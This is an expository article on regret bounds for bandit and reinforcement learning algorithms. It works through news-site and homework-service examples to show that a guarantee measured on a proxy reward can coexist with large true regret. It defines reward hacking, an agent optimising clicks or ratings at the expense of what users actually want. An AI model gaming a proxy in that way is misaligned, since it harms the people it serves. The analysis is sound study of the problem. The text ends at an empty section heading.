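# How regret guarantees for learning agents depend on the reward function they are measured against

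## Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

In machine learning and statistics, the regret of a learning algorithm is how much less total reward it is expected to earn while learning than a benchmark policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers use regret to analyse systems that must act before anyone knows which actions are good, such as recommenders, clinical trials that shift patients towards the better treatment, and reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. A regret guarantee, or regret bound, is a theorem that gives an upper limit on regret. Many of these theorems show that regret per decision shrinks to zero as the algorithm makes more decisions.

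An algorithm with vanishing regret does nearly as well as the benchmark when the same reward function scores both. Whether that is good behaviour depends on how good the benchmark is and on whether the reward function captures what anyone wanted. The definitions below make both dependences explicit.

### The bandit problem

Suppose a news site shows each visitor one of three items and records a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The click probabilities are 0.10 for item A, 0.08 for item B and 0.05 for item C. The recommender starts without these probabilities and can estimate each one only by showing the item. Each time it shows item C, it gets more data about C but receives 0.05 fewer clicks on average than if it had shown item A.

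This is a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing which slot machine ("one-armed bandit") to play next, so actions are also called "arms". In the basic version, each action $a$ has a fixed probability distribution of rewards with mean $\mu_a$, and the algorithm receives an independent draw from that distribution each time it picks $a$. The largest mean reward is $\mu^*$, here 0.10. The gap of an action is $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$, so item B has a gap of 0.02 and item C a gap of 0.05.

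If $a_t$ is the action in round $t$, the cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right].$$

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call this quantity the pseudo-regret, to keep it apart from other kinds of regret. They also rewrite it in a form that is often easier to think with. Let $N_a(T)$ be the number of times the algorithm picks action $a$ in the first $T$ rounds. Then

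$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

Regret grows only when the algorithm uses an inferior action, and each use adds that action's gap. A recommender that picks items at random for 10,000 visitors shows B and C about 3,333 times each, so its regret is 3,333 × 0.02 + 3,333 × 0.05, or about 233 clicks. The formula uses mean rewards rather than observed clicks, so a lucky run of clicks does not lower the regret. Nobody can compute the regret from the site's logs, because the calculation requires the true means, which are unknown.

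### Sublinear regret

The random recommender loses about 0.023 clicks per visitor for as long as it runs, so its regret is linear in $T$. Regret is sublinear when $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, and an algorithm with this property is called a no-regret algorithm. The name is slightly misleading because total regret can keep growing forever. For example, an algorithm whose regret is $10\sqrt{T}$ has a total regret of 1,000 at $T = 10{,}000$, or 0.1 per round. At $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the total is 10,000, but the regret per round is only 0.01.

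Whether such a figure is impressive depends on the scale of the rewards. Over 10,000 visitors, item A earns only 1,000 clicks on average, so even a recommender that never got a click would meet a guarantee of "at most $10\sqrt{T}$". Over a million visitors, the same guarantee allows a loss of 10,000 of item A's 100,000 expected clicks, which the random recommender would exceed by losing about 23,300.

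Robbins (1952) studied an early form of regret in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. He considered two coins of unknown bias and a player who earns a dollar for each head, and measured a rule by its long-run loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". The rule of keeping the same coin after heads and switching after tails loses up to about 17 cents a toss. Robbins then gave a rule whose average loss goes to zero. The player tosses each coin at rounds fixed in advance, which become ever rarer but never stop, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better average so far. James Hannan, who had studied under Robbins, worked on repeated games, where an opponent, rather than a fixed distribution, determines the payoffs. According to *Conditional Universal Consistency*, Blackwell in 1956 and Hannan in 1957 designed the first rules that guarantee an average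 payoff at least as high as if the player had known the long-run frequencies of the outcomes. Few people noticed Hannan's results until computer scientists rediscovered them in the 1990s, as Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) recount in *A Conversation with James Hannan*. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) use the word "regret" for $T\mu^*$ minus the expected total reward.

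Lai and Robbins also worked out how slowly regret can grow. They considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every problem in a given class where the means differ. Under mild conditions, any such rule must use each inferior action $a$ at least about $\ln T / I_a$ times in the long run. Here $I_a$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distribution of $a$ and that of the best action, which measures how easily the two can be told apart from data. They constructed rules that attain this limit. For the news site, the limit is roughly $11.4 \ln T$ clicks of regret, or about 158 clicks when $T$ is a million. Because the result is asymptotic, this figure indicates the scale of the regret but is not a strict minimum at that $T$. Most of the loss comes from item B, which is harder to distinguish from A and so has to be shown about 5,800 times at the limit,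 compared with about 830 for C.

Low regret is therefore achievable, and very low regret is achievable in simple problems. But regret is measured against the single best item, so if all three items are very bad, a no-regret recommender converges on the least bad one.

### Markov decision processes

A bandit model assumes that an agent's choice has no effect on its later options. This is false for real recommenders, because a reader who gets lurid headlines for a week may come back in a different mood, or not at all. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such effects by adding states. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, chooses an action $a$, and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. It then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A bandit is an MDP with one state. In an MDP, a policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, a probability for each action.

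Since rewards arrive over time, the model needs a way of adding them up. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return of a run is $r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$, and the expected return of a policy is

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. "Return" below means expected return unless the text refers to a single run.

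Many theorems replace discounting with episodes, in which the agent acts for $H$ steps before the environment resets. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) defines regret in this setting as the sum, over episodes, of the optimal policy's expected reward minus that of the policy the agent used. For small, fully enumerated MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions, *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) proves expected regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ over $K$ episodes once $K$ is large enough, which matches the known lower bound up to a constant. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states the lower bound as $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, which is the same expression because $T = HK$ counts individual steps. For a problem of fixed size, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves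 the regret per episode.

Resets do more work here than one might think. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) treats an agent that never restarts, and defines regret as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V^*(s_t) - V^{\pi}_t(s_t)\right],$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ is the best achievable return from the state the agent has reached at step $t$, and $V^{\pi}_t(s_t)$ is the return that its own policy obtains from there. The benchmark starts afresh from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that blunders into a bad region in its first few steps, and then makes the best of it, adds no further regret under this definition, although a wiser agent would never have gone there. The paper itself notes that the agent may enter bad states early on with no restart to rescue it, and treats this as a fundamental limitation of the setting.

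### Return as an inner product

To compare what one policy earns under two different reward functions, it helps to separate the agent's behaviour from the scoring of that behaviour. The occupancy measure does this. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

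The entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If one lists them as a vector, and lists the rewards $r(s,a)$ as another vector in the same order, then

$$J_r(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot r = \sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Suppose, for example, that a reader of the news site is either fresh or weary. At each visit the site shows a report or a teaser (a headline that overstates what the article contains). The reader is fresh at the next visit after a report and weary after a teaser. Every reader starts out fresh. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, which we can interpret as a 90% chance that the reader returns after each visit. The occupancy measure is then the expected number of visits of each type, and a reader makes ten visits on average.

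The table gives the occupancy measures of two policies, "always report" and "always teaser", along with two reward functions. One is the chance of a click, and the other is how worthwhile the reader would, on reflection, judge the visit.

| State, action | Occupancy, always report | Occupancy, always teaser | Reward: clicks | Reward: worth to reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, report | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
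| Fresh, teaser | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Weary, report | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weary, teaser | 0 | 9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Under "always teaser", the reader is fresh on the first visit and weary on the later visits, which number 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 in expectation. The return in clicks is 1 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.3. "Always report" has a return of 10 × 0.5 = 5. With the second reward column, the occupancy columns stay the same, but the returns are 0.2 for "always teaser" and 8 for "always report".

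Karwowski and colleagues point out that the formula turns the search for an optimal policy into a geometry problem. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners), and every corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. The return is a linear function on this polytope. The environment determines the polytope, so changing the reward function changes only the direction in which the return increases.

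### True reward, proxy reward and the subscript on regret

The true reward, $R$, is the reward function that expresses what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or observe it. The proxy reward, $\hat R$, is the reward function the agent trains on. On the news site, worth to the reader is the true reward and clicks are the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues argue that people can rarely specify a complex task exactly, so it is often more appropriate to treat the reward function as a proxy for the objective than as its definition.

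Regret needs a subscript to show which reward function it uses. For a single policy and any reward function $r$, define

$$\mathrm{Reg}_r(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi).$$

If an agent uses policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ in successive episodes (successive readers, on the news site), its cumulative regret $\mathrm{Reg}_r(K)$ is the expected sum of these terms. Proxy regret is $\mathrm{Reg}_{\hat R}$ and true regret is $\mathrm{Reg}_R$. The benchmark here is the best of all policies, but the subscript means the same thing with a weaker benchmark.

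In this definition, the reward function both scores the agent's behaviour and determines the policy it is compared with. Starting with a fresh reader, the news site has only three deterministic behaviours: always report, always teaser, and alternating between a teaser for the fresh reader and a report for the weary one. In clicks, these earn 5, 6.3 and about 6.16 respectively, so "always teaser" is the benchmark for proxy regret. In worth to the reader, they earn 8, 0.2 and about 3.42, so "always report" is the benchmark for true regret.

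"Always teaser" therefore has a proxy regret of 0 and a true regret of 7.8. If a learning algorithm trains on clicks and has sublinear proxy regret, its proxy regret per reader tends to zero. In this example, that means it shows teasers nearly all the time, and its true regret per reader tends to 7.8. Its total true regret grows linearly with the number of readers, and the more reliably the algorithm learns, the sooner it reaches the rate of 7.8 per reader. High proxy return with poor true return is known as reward hacking. The theorem about the algorithm is still correct, but it bounds $\mathrm{Reg}_{\hat R}$, which most papers would write as plain $\mathrm{Reg}$ because their models contain only one reward function.

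## How to read a regret bound and find the reward function in its proof

Papers usually state a regret bound in one line, such as "regret of order $\sqrt{T}$". To learn what the bound means for a particular system, a reader has to look in the theorem and its assumptions for the answers to six questions.

1. Which reward function computes the two totals? In most theorems it is the one that generates the agent's feedback.
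2. What is the benchmark? It may be the best single action, the best policy, the best entry on a list of strategies, or the agent's own choices with some of them replaced.
3. Which environments does the theorem cover? Some theorems need click rates that never change, while others allow any sequence of rewards.
4. Does the bound hold in expectation, with high probability, or on average over a prior (a probability distribution over the environments the agent might face)?
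5. Over what horizon does it hold? A bound may hold after every round, only beyond some number of rounds, or only in the limit.
6. What resets does it assume? An agent that starts each episode afresh can recover from any mistake, but an agent without resets may fall into a trap, a state that causes permanent loss and has no exit.

A bound on expected regret can allow large losses in rare runs. An algorithm that loses nothing in 99% of runs and 10,000 clicks in the other 1% has an expected regret of only 100 clicks. A high-probability bound has the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is at most $B$", where $B$ normally grows as $\delta$ shrinks. A bound on expected regret implies a high-probability bound, but a weak one. If expected regret is at most 100 clicks, this guarantees only that regret reaches 1,000 clicks in at most 10% of runs.

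### Four kinds of regret on one example

Suppose a news site serves 1,000 visitors in the morning and 1,000 in the evening, and the click rates of its three items depend on the time of day.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Evening | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Under a fixed rule, the site shows item A in the morning and item B in the evening. The expected total is 60 + 60 = 120 clicks.

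External regret compares the rule with the best single action. Showing A all day would earn 80 clicks, B also 80, and C 120. The rule earned 120 too, so its external regret is 0.

Swap regret compares the agent's record with the best version of it that can be made by replacing each action, everywhere it occurs, with the same alternative or leaving it unchanged. Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* gives the example of an investor who hears that "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". Here the best replacement turns every A into C and leaves B alone, which earns 100 + 60 = 160 clicks, so the rule's swap regret is 40.

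Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because "replace everything with C" is one of the replacements the benchmark allows. When the agent sees the reward of every action after each round, Blum and Mansour give rates of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for external regret and $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ for swap regret, where $N$ is the number of actions. At these rates, pushing average regret below a given level takes about $N$ times as many rounds for swap regret. Swap regret matters most in games. If every player's swap regret is sublinear, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by departing from the action recommended to it.

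Simple regret is the shortfall of the one policy that the designer keeps after the learning phase. Suppose the site now settles on one item permanently, and future visitors come equally often in the morning and the evening. The average click rates are 0.04 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.06 for C. The site's simple regret is 0.02 clicks per visitor if it keeps B and 0 if it keeps C.

A bound on cumulative regret often yields a bound on simple regret. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) derives one by picking one of the agent's $K$ policies uniformly at random. The expected shortfall of that policy equals the expected cumulative regret divided by $K$. This argument needs the environment and the distribution of starting states to be the same in every episode. The news site breaks that condition because its click rates change during the day. An item drawn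 from its record is either A or B, each with a simple regret of 0.02, although the external regret per visitor was 0.

Bayesian regret averages regret over a prior. Suppose the site's designer gives 99% probability to the table above and 1% to a case in which item C is a popular story with a click rate of 0.30 all day. C would then earn 600 clicks, and the rule's external regret would be 480. The Bayesian regret is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 480 = 4.8 clicks. A bound of 5 on Bayesian regret would be correct, but the site could still lose 480 clicks in the case its designer thought unlikely. This matters for posterior sampling, a family of algorithms that draw one plausible environment from the agent's current beliefs and act optimally for it. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) points out that earlier work on posterior sampling for reinforcement learning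 bounded only Bayesian regret.

The same rule, on the same clicks, thus has a regret of 0, 40, 0.02 per visitor or 4.8. All four figures are based only on clicks, so they would be the same even if every reader were dissatisfied.

### The UCB1 bound, line by line

Following one proof from beginning to end helps show how the reward function enters a guarantee. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses a bandit algorithm called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". The paper proves a bound that holds after any number of rounds, whereas Lai and Robbins's result holds only in the limit. In the derivation below, an R in a line's number marks a line where the reward enters.

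Each time the agent picks action $a$, it observes a number $X_t$ between 0 and 1. Given everything that happened before, this number has mean $\mu_a$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid \text{past},\ a_t = a] = \mu_a, \qquad 0 \le X_t \le 1. \tag{R1}$$

Let $\hat\mu_{a,s}$ be the average of the first $s$ observations from action $a$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of bounded observations strays far from its mean. For any $c \ge 0$,

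$$\mathbb{P}(\hat\mu_{a,s} \ge \mu_a + c) \le e^{-2sc^2}, \qquad \mathbb{P}(\hat\mu_{a,s} \le \mu_a - c) \le e^{-2sc^2}. \tag{R2}$$

The next step is to choose a width for the confidence interval around the average. UCB1 uses

$$c_{t,s} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s}}. \tag{3}$$

With this width, both probabilities in (R2) are at most $e^{-4\ln t} = t^{-4}$. An action's interval narrows as the agent takes that action and widens slowly while the agent takes others.

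The algorithm tries each action once. After that, it scores each action by the top of its confidence interval and picks the action with the highest score. If the agent has used action $a$ on $N_a(t)$ of the first $t$ rounds, the score, or index, is

$$\hat\mu_{a,N_a(t)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a(t)}}. \tag{R4}$$

An action can have a high index because its average is high or because the agent has few observations of it. This is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the optimism is mistaken, taking the action produces data that correct it.

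Now take an action $a$ that is worse than the best one, and suppose that its index is at least as high as the best action's index. Say that the agent has used $a$ on $s_a$ rounds and the best action on $s$ rounds. Then at least one of three things must be true:

$$\hat\mu_{*,s} \le \mu^* - c_{t,s}, \qquad \hat\mu_{a,s_a} \ge \mu_a + c_{t,s_a}, \qquad \mu^* < \mu_a + 2c_{t,s_a}. \tag{R5}$$

In words, the best action's average reward is unusually far below its true mean, or the worse action's average is unusually far above its own, or the worse action's interval is still too wide to separate the two. If all three were false, the best action's index would exceed $\mu^*$, $\mu^*$ would be at least $\mu_a + 2c_{t,s_a}$, and that sum would exceed the worse action's index.

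The condition that the interval is too wide stops being possible after enough observations. It requires $2c_{t,s_a}$ to exceed the gap $\Delta_a$, and this cannot happen in the first $T$ rounds once

$$s_a \ge \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a^2}. \tag{R6}$$

Beyond that point, the agent can pick $a$ only when one of the two averages has strayed outside its interval. The numbers of observations $s$ and $s_a$ are themselves random, so the proof allows for every possible pair. There are at most $t^2$ pairs at time $t$, and each contributes a probability of at most $2t^{-4}$. Adding these to the count in (R6) gives

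$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] \le \left\lceil \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a^2} \right\rceil + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} t^2 \cdot 2t^{-4} \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}. \tag{R7}$$

Each use of $a$ costs $\Delta_a$, so the last step multiplies by the gap and adds up the worse actions:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] \le \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a > 0}\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a \Delta_a. \tag{R8}$$

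The same reward enters at every line except (3). The $\mu_a$ at the centre of the confidence intervals is the mean of the observed number $X_t$. The gap in (R6) is a difference between two such means, as is the gap in (R8), which determines how much regret each mistake adds. The proof uses only (R1) about $X_t$. Auer and colleagues add that successive observations need not be independent, as long as the conditional mean stays at $\mu_a$. $X_t$ could be a click, a rating or the output of a miscalibrated sensor, and the theorem would bound regret measured in that quantity.

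### What the bound is worth in numbers

On the simpler news site, with constant click rates of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05, the gaps are 0.02 for item B and 0.05 for item C. Over a million visitors, (R7) allows about 276,000 showings of B and 44,000 of C, and (R8) limits regret to about 7,740 clicks. This is a meaningful guarantee, since showing only item A would earn 100,000. Over 10,000 visitors the limit is about 5,160 clicks, which is useless because even showing only item C would lose no more than 500. It takes about 300,000 visitors before the bound guarantees that UCB1 does at least as well as picking items at random.

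The limit at a million visitors is also about 49 times the 158 clicks of the Lai–Robbins calculation. Part of the difference comes from the constants in the proof. For instance, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, uses a slightly narrower interval and gets 6 instead of the 8 in (R6). Another part comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the fact that rare clicks vary less than frequent ones.

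A regret bound is a poor guide to which algorithm will do best. Auer and colleagues ran several algorithms on seven simulated bandit problems for 100,000 rounds, averaging over 100 runs. A variant of UCB1 that adjusts its intervals to the observed variance did substantially better than UCB1 on essentially all the problems, but the researchers could not prove a regret bound for the variant.

The bound in (R8) also grows without limit as a gap shrinks towards zero, and *Online Learning* (2019) notes that it can become meaningless when gaps are too small. Regret itself stays bounded because an action with a tiny gap does little harm. With two actions and a gap of $\Delta$, regret is at most $\Delta T$ however often the agent errs, and at most about $8\ln T/\Delta$ by (R8). The smaller of these two bounds is largest when they are equal, at $\Delta = \sqrt{8\ln T/T}$. For a million rounds, that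 is a gap of about 0.0105 and a regret of about 10,500. Chen and colleagues extend this argument to $A$ actions and obtain an expected regret of order $\sqrt{AT\ln T}$, whatever the gaps. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) instead states a UCB bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, so two texts can give different kinds of guarantee for nearly the same algorithm.

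These gaps are differences in the observed signal. A lurid item with a click rate of 0.30 would stand out so clearly from the other three that the agent would need few observations to settle on it, and the bound would shrink. A small bound is a sign that the signal separates the actions well, whether or not it ranks them in the right order.

The inequality (R7) can guarantee a large true regret even while it keeps proxy regret small. Suppose that the items' worth to the reader is 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, while UCB1 observes only clicks. Over a million visitors, (R7) limits B and C to about 320,500 showings in total, so the site must show A at least 679,500 times in expectation. Each of those showings yields 0.4 less worth than showing B would. True regret is therefore at least 271,800, out of the 600,000 that B would have yielded, while proxy regret stays below 7,740.

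### Three other rates and their assumptions

UCB1 needs click rates that stay the same and actions that don't affect later options. Several other settings have their own standard results. EXP3 is a bandit algorithm for rewards that follow no statistical pattern, and UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration) applies UCB1's optimism to MDPs. In the table, $A$ is the number of actions, $S$ the number of states, $H$ the length of an episode and $T$ the total number of rounds or steps. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

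| | Lai–Robbins lower bound | EXP3 | UCBVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | at least $\sum_a (\Delta_a/I_a)\ln T$ | at most $2.63\sqrt{TA\ln A}$ | $\tilde O(\sqrt{HSAT})$ |
| Reward | draws from fixed distributions of a known form | any numbers from 0 to 1 | a known function with values from 0 to 1 |
| Benchmark | best action | best single action in hindsight | best policy from each episode's starting state |
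| Kind of statement | in expectation | in expectation | with probability at least $1-\delta$ |
| Horizon | limit of large $T$ | any $T$ known in advance | $T \ge H^3S^3A$ and $SA \ge H$ |
| Resets | none needed | none needed | after every $H$ steps |

Lai and Robbins's lower bound covers only rules that do well on every problem in the class. Without that condition it would be false, since a rule that always shows item A has zero regret whenever A is best. Their theorem also assumes that an action could always have a mean slightly above the current best, so the agent can never stop checking. An agent that knows the best mean in advance no longer has that reason to keep checking. *Bounded Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) discusses policies that use this knowledge to keep total regret below a constant, however long the agent runs.

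*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) presents EXP3. It assumes that the rewards for every action in every round are fixed before play begins, by any method. The agent sees only the reward for the action it picks. EXP3 picks actions at random, favouring those with high estimated total rewards. It estimates the chosen action's reward by dividing the observed reward by the probability of picking that action, and it records zero for the other actions. On average, these estimates equal the fixed rewards. So here too the guarantee applies to whatever reward numbers the agent received.

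The EXP3 theorem uses a modest benchmark, the best single action for the whole period, so an algorithm can satisfy the theorem and still miss every change in which action is best. The theorem also scores the benchmark on the same sequence of rewards that the agent faced. If the agent's earlier choices influence later rewards, playing the best single action throughout might have produced a different sequence. Accounting for that requires a different measure, called policy regret.

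Bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ and $\ln T$ differ in whether the rewards can depend on $T$. Lai and Robbins hold the reward distributions fixed while $T$ grows, whereas the EXP3 analysis first fixes $T$ and then allows the worst rewards for that $T$. Auer and colleagues show that the larger bound does not require an adversary. Even if the rewards are independent draws, for any algorithm and any $T$ there are distributions that cause an expected regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$. The hard cases have gaps of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, too small to detect in the time available.

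For the three-item site with a million visitors, the explicit constants give EXP3 a bound of about 4,775 clicks, lower than the 7,740 for UCB1, even though its bound requires much weaker assumptions. At ten million visitors, UCB1 has the lower bound, at 9,030 clicks compared with about 15,100 for EXP3.

UCBVI estimates how actions move the agent between states, adds a bonus to the estimated value of each poorly explored state and action, and plans as if those optimistic values were correct. Azar and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, a known episode length and a fresh start in every episode. They also assume that the chances of moving from one state to another are the same at every step of an episode. When those chances can vary by step, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* assumes, the rate for a version of the same algorithm rises by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$,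 to $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^2SAT})$.

The full UCBVI bound for $K$ episodes is

$$30HL\sqrt{SAK} + 2500H^2S^2AL^2 + 4H^{3/2}\sqrt{KL}, \qquad L = \ln(5HSAT/\delta).$$

The constants matter a great deal. With 10 states, 5 actions, episodes of 10 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the condition $T \ge H^3S^3A$ holds from 500,000 episodes on. But no agent can lose more than $HK$ in total, and the bound stays above $HK$ until about 18 billion episodes. Chen and colleagues remark that much of the earlier literature could prove sharp guarantees only for enormous numbers of samples, and they discuss later algorithms that reduce this problem. A reader applying a bound to an actual system should put the system's numbers into the full expression before trusting the rate.

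In UCBVI, the agent knows the reward function from the start and has to learn only the environment's transitions. Azar and colleagues say that an extension to unknown, noisy rewards "poses no real difficulty". This is right as a statement about statistics, because averaging observations is easier than estimating transitions. But the extension involves only estimating the mean of a signal that the agent can observe, and their model does not address whether someone has chosen the right signal.

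### Why a theorem about every reward function favours none

The UCB1 and UCBVI theorems hold for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. If the true reward also lies in that range, it may seem that the theorem must cover it. To see why this is a mistake, write $\mathrm{Reg}_r(T; r')$ for the regret, measured with reward function $r$, of an agent whose feedback comes from $r'$. The theorem has the form

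$$\text{for every } r \text{ in the class:} \quad \mathrm{Reg}_r(T; r) \le B(T).$$

The theorem bounds $\mathrm{Reg}_r(T; r)$, where the agent is trained on the same reward $r$ that its regret is measured against. Setting $r = \hat R$ gives a bound on $\mathrm{Reg}_{\hat R}(T; \hat R)$, the proxy regret of an agent trained on the proxy. Setting $r = R$ gives a bound on $\mathrm{Reg}_R(T; R)$, the true regret of an agent trained on the true reward, but nobody has built that agent. A designer who trains on a proxy wants to know $\mathrm{Reg}_R(T; \hat R)$, the true regret of the agent trained on the proxy, and no choice of $r$ gives a bound on it.

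With the click rates and worth figures used above, the long-run regret per visitor is as follows.

| Agent observes | Regret in clicks | Regret in worth to reader |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0 | 0.4 |
| Worth to reader | 0.02 | 0 |

The two zeros follow from the theorem, but the 0.4 and the 0.02 depend on how clicks relate to worth, and the theorem includes no assumption about that.

The theorem still holds if the reward is reversed, because if $r$ has values between 0 and 1, so does $1 - r$. Suppose a programmer makes a sign error and the site records 1 when a visitor does not click. UCB1 will then learn to show item C, the least clicked of the three, and its regret on the recorded signal will still be sublinear. The theorem covers both the intended program and the faulty one, so it cannot be evidence that a given site is running the intended one.

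The difficulty remains even when a theorem narrows the class of reward functions. Many theorems assume, for example, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which lets the agent learn faster. If the class still contains two reward functions with different best policies, the theorem guarantees that the agent will pursue whichever one generates its feedback.

The generality is still useful because it leaves the designer with one condition to check. For UCB1, the theorem bounds true regret if the $\mu_a$ in (R1) is the true reward of each action. Random noise doesn't violate this condition. If the site asks every reader whether the visit was worthwhile, and the answers are erratic but right on average, then $\mu_a$ is the worth of item $a$ and the bound applies to true regret. But if disappointed readers tend to leave without answering, and the site counts silence as a yes, then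 $\mu_a$ is too high for the items that disappoint most, and the agent's confidence intervals will narrow around the inflated values just as fast.

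## How a bound on proxy regret converts into a bound on true regret

A bound on proxy regret implies a bound on true regret once we add an assumption about how far apart the two reward functions are. The simplest assumption is that the error is at most $e$ for every action. This makes the proof short, but the resulting bound is often too large to be useful. A finer theorem treats overestimates and underestimates differently.

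Suppose a homework service can answer a pupil's question by explaining the method (arm A), giving a hint (arm B), or giving the finished answer (arm C). Its goal is for pupils to be able to solve a similar problem afterwards, but it trains on whether they click "helpful".

| | True mean: solves a similar problem | Proxy mean: clicks "helpful" | Proxy minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, method | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
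| B, hint | 0.5 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| C, answer | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

The service runs UCB1 on the clicks for a million questions. C, the finished answer, is the best arm for clicks, with gaps of 0.2 to A and 0.25 to B, so the UCB1 bound limits proxy regret to about 1,000 clicks. The same proof limits the expected number of uses of A and B to about 4,540 combined. The service therefore gives the finished answer at least about 995,460 times in expectation, losing 0.5 each time compared with explaining the method. Its true regret is at least about 497,700, compared with about 233,300 for picking arms at random.

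### The basic conversion

Let $R(a)$ and $\hat R(a)$ be the true and proxy means of action $a$, and suppose that they differ by at most $e$ for every action. Let $a^*$ be the best action under the true reward and $\hat a$ the best under the proxy. If the agent picks $a_t$ in round $t$, then

$$R(a^*) - R(a_t) \;\le\; \big[\hat R(a^*) + e\big] - \big[\hat R(a_t) - e\big] \;\le\; \hat R(\hat a) - \hat R(a_t) + 2e.$$

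The first inequality uses the limit on the error twice, once for the best action and once for the agent's. The second holds because no action has a higher proxy mean than $\hat a$. Adding up the rounds and taking expectations gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(T;\hat R) \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_{\hat R}(T;\hat R) + 2eT.$$

The proof makes no assumption about the learning algorithm, so the conversion applies to any bound on proxy regret.

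The factor of 2 is necessary because the proxy can undervalue the best action and overvalue another at the same time. Suppose the proxy means were 0.6 for A, 0.601 for B and 0.2 for C. The largest error would be 0.101, so the conversion would bound the loss per question at 0.202, and an agent that settled on B would lose 0.2.

The bound needs only a small change when errors vary over time. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, considers an adversary who alters the losses that a learner faces. If $C$ is the sum, over rounds, of the largest change to any action's expected loss, then regret on the altered losses differs from regret on the original ones by at most $2C$. If the error is at most $e$ in every round, then $C \le eT$, which gives the $2eT$ above. But if the "helpful" button malfunctions for only 500 of the million questions,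 $C$ is at most 500 and the extra term is at most 1,000.

According to Ito, if the corruption affects only what the learner observes, regret should be measured on the original losses, which corresponds to true regret here. Ito studies a problem in which the learner sees the loss of all $N$ options after each round and the best option leads by a gap $\Delta$. Regret on the altered losses can be as low as order $\ln N/\Delta + \sqrt{C\ln N/\Delta}$, while the best rate for regret on the original losses is $\ln N/\Delta + C$, which grows linearly with the corruption $C$.

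A similar step works when the feedback consists of an agent's choices. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) studies a learner that infers the agent's objective from these choices. If $C$ of the observed choices were mistakes, the learner's regret against the best choices exceeds its regret against the observed ones by at most a constant times $C$.

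### The discounted version

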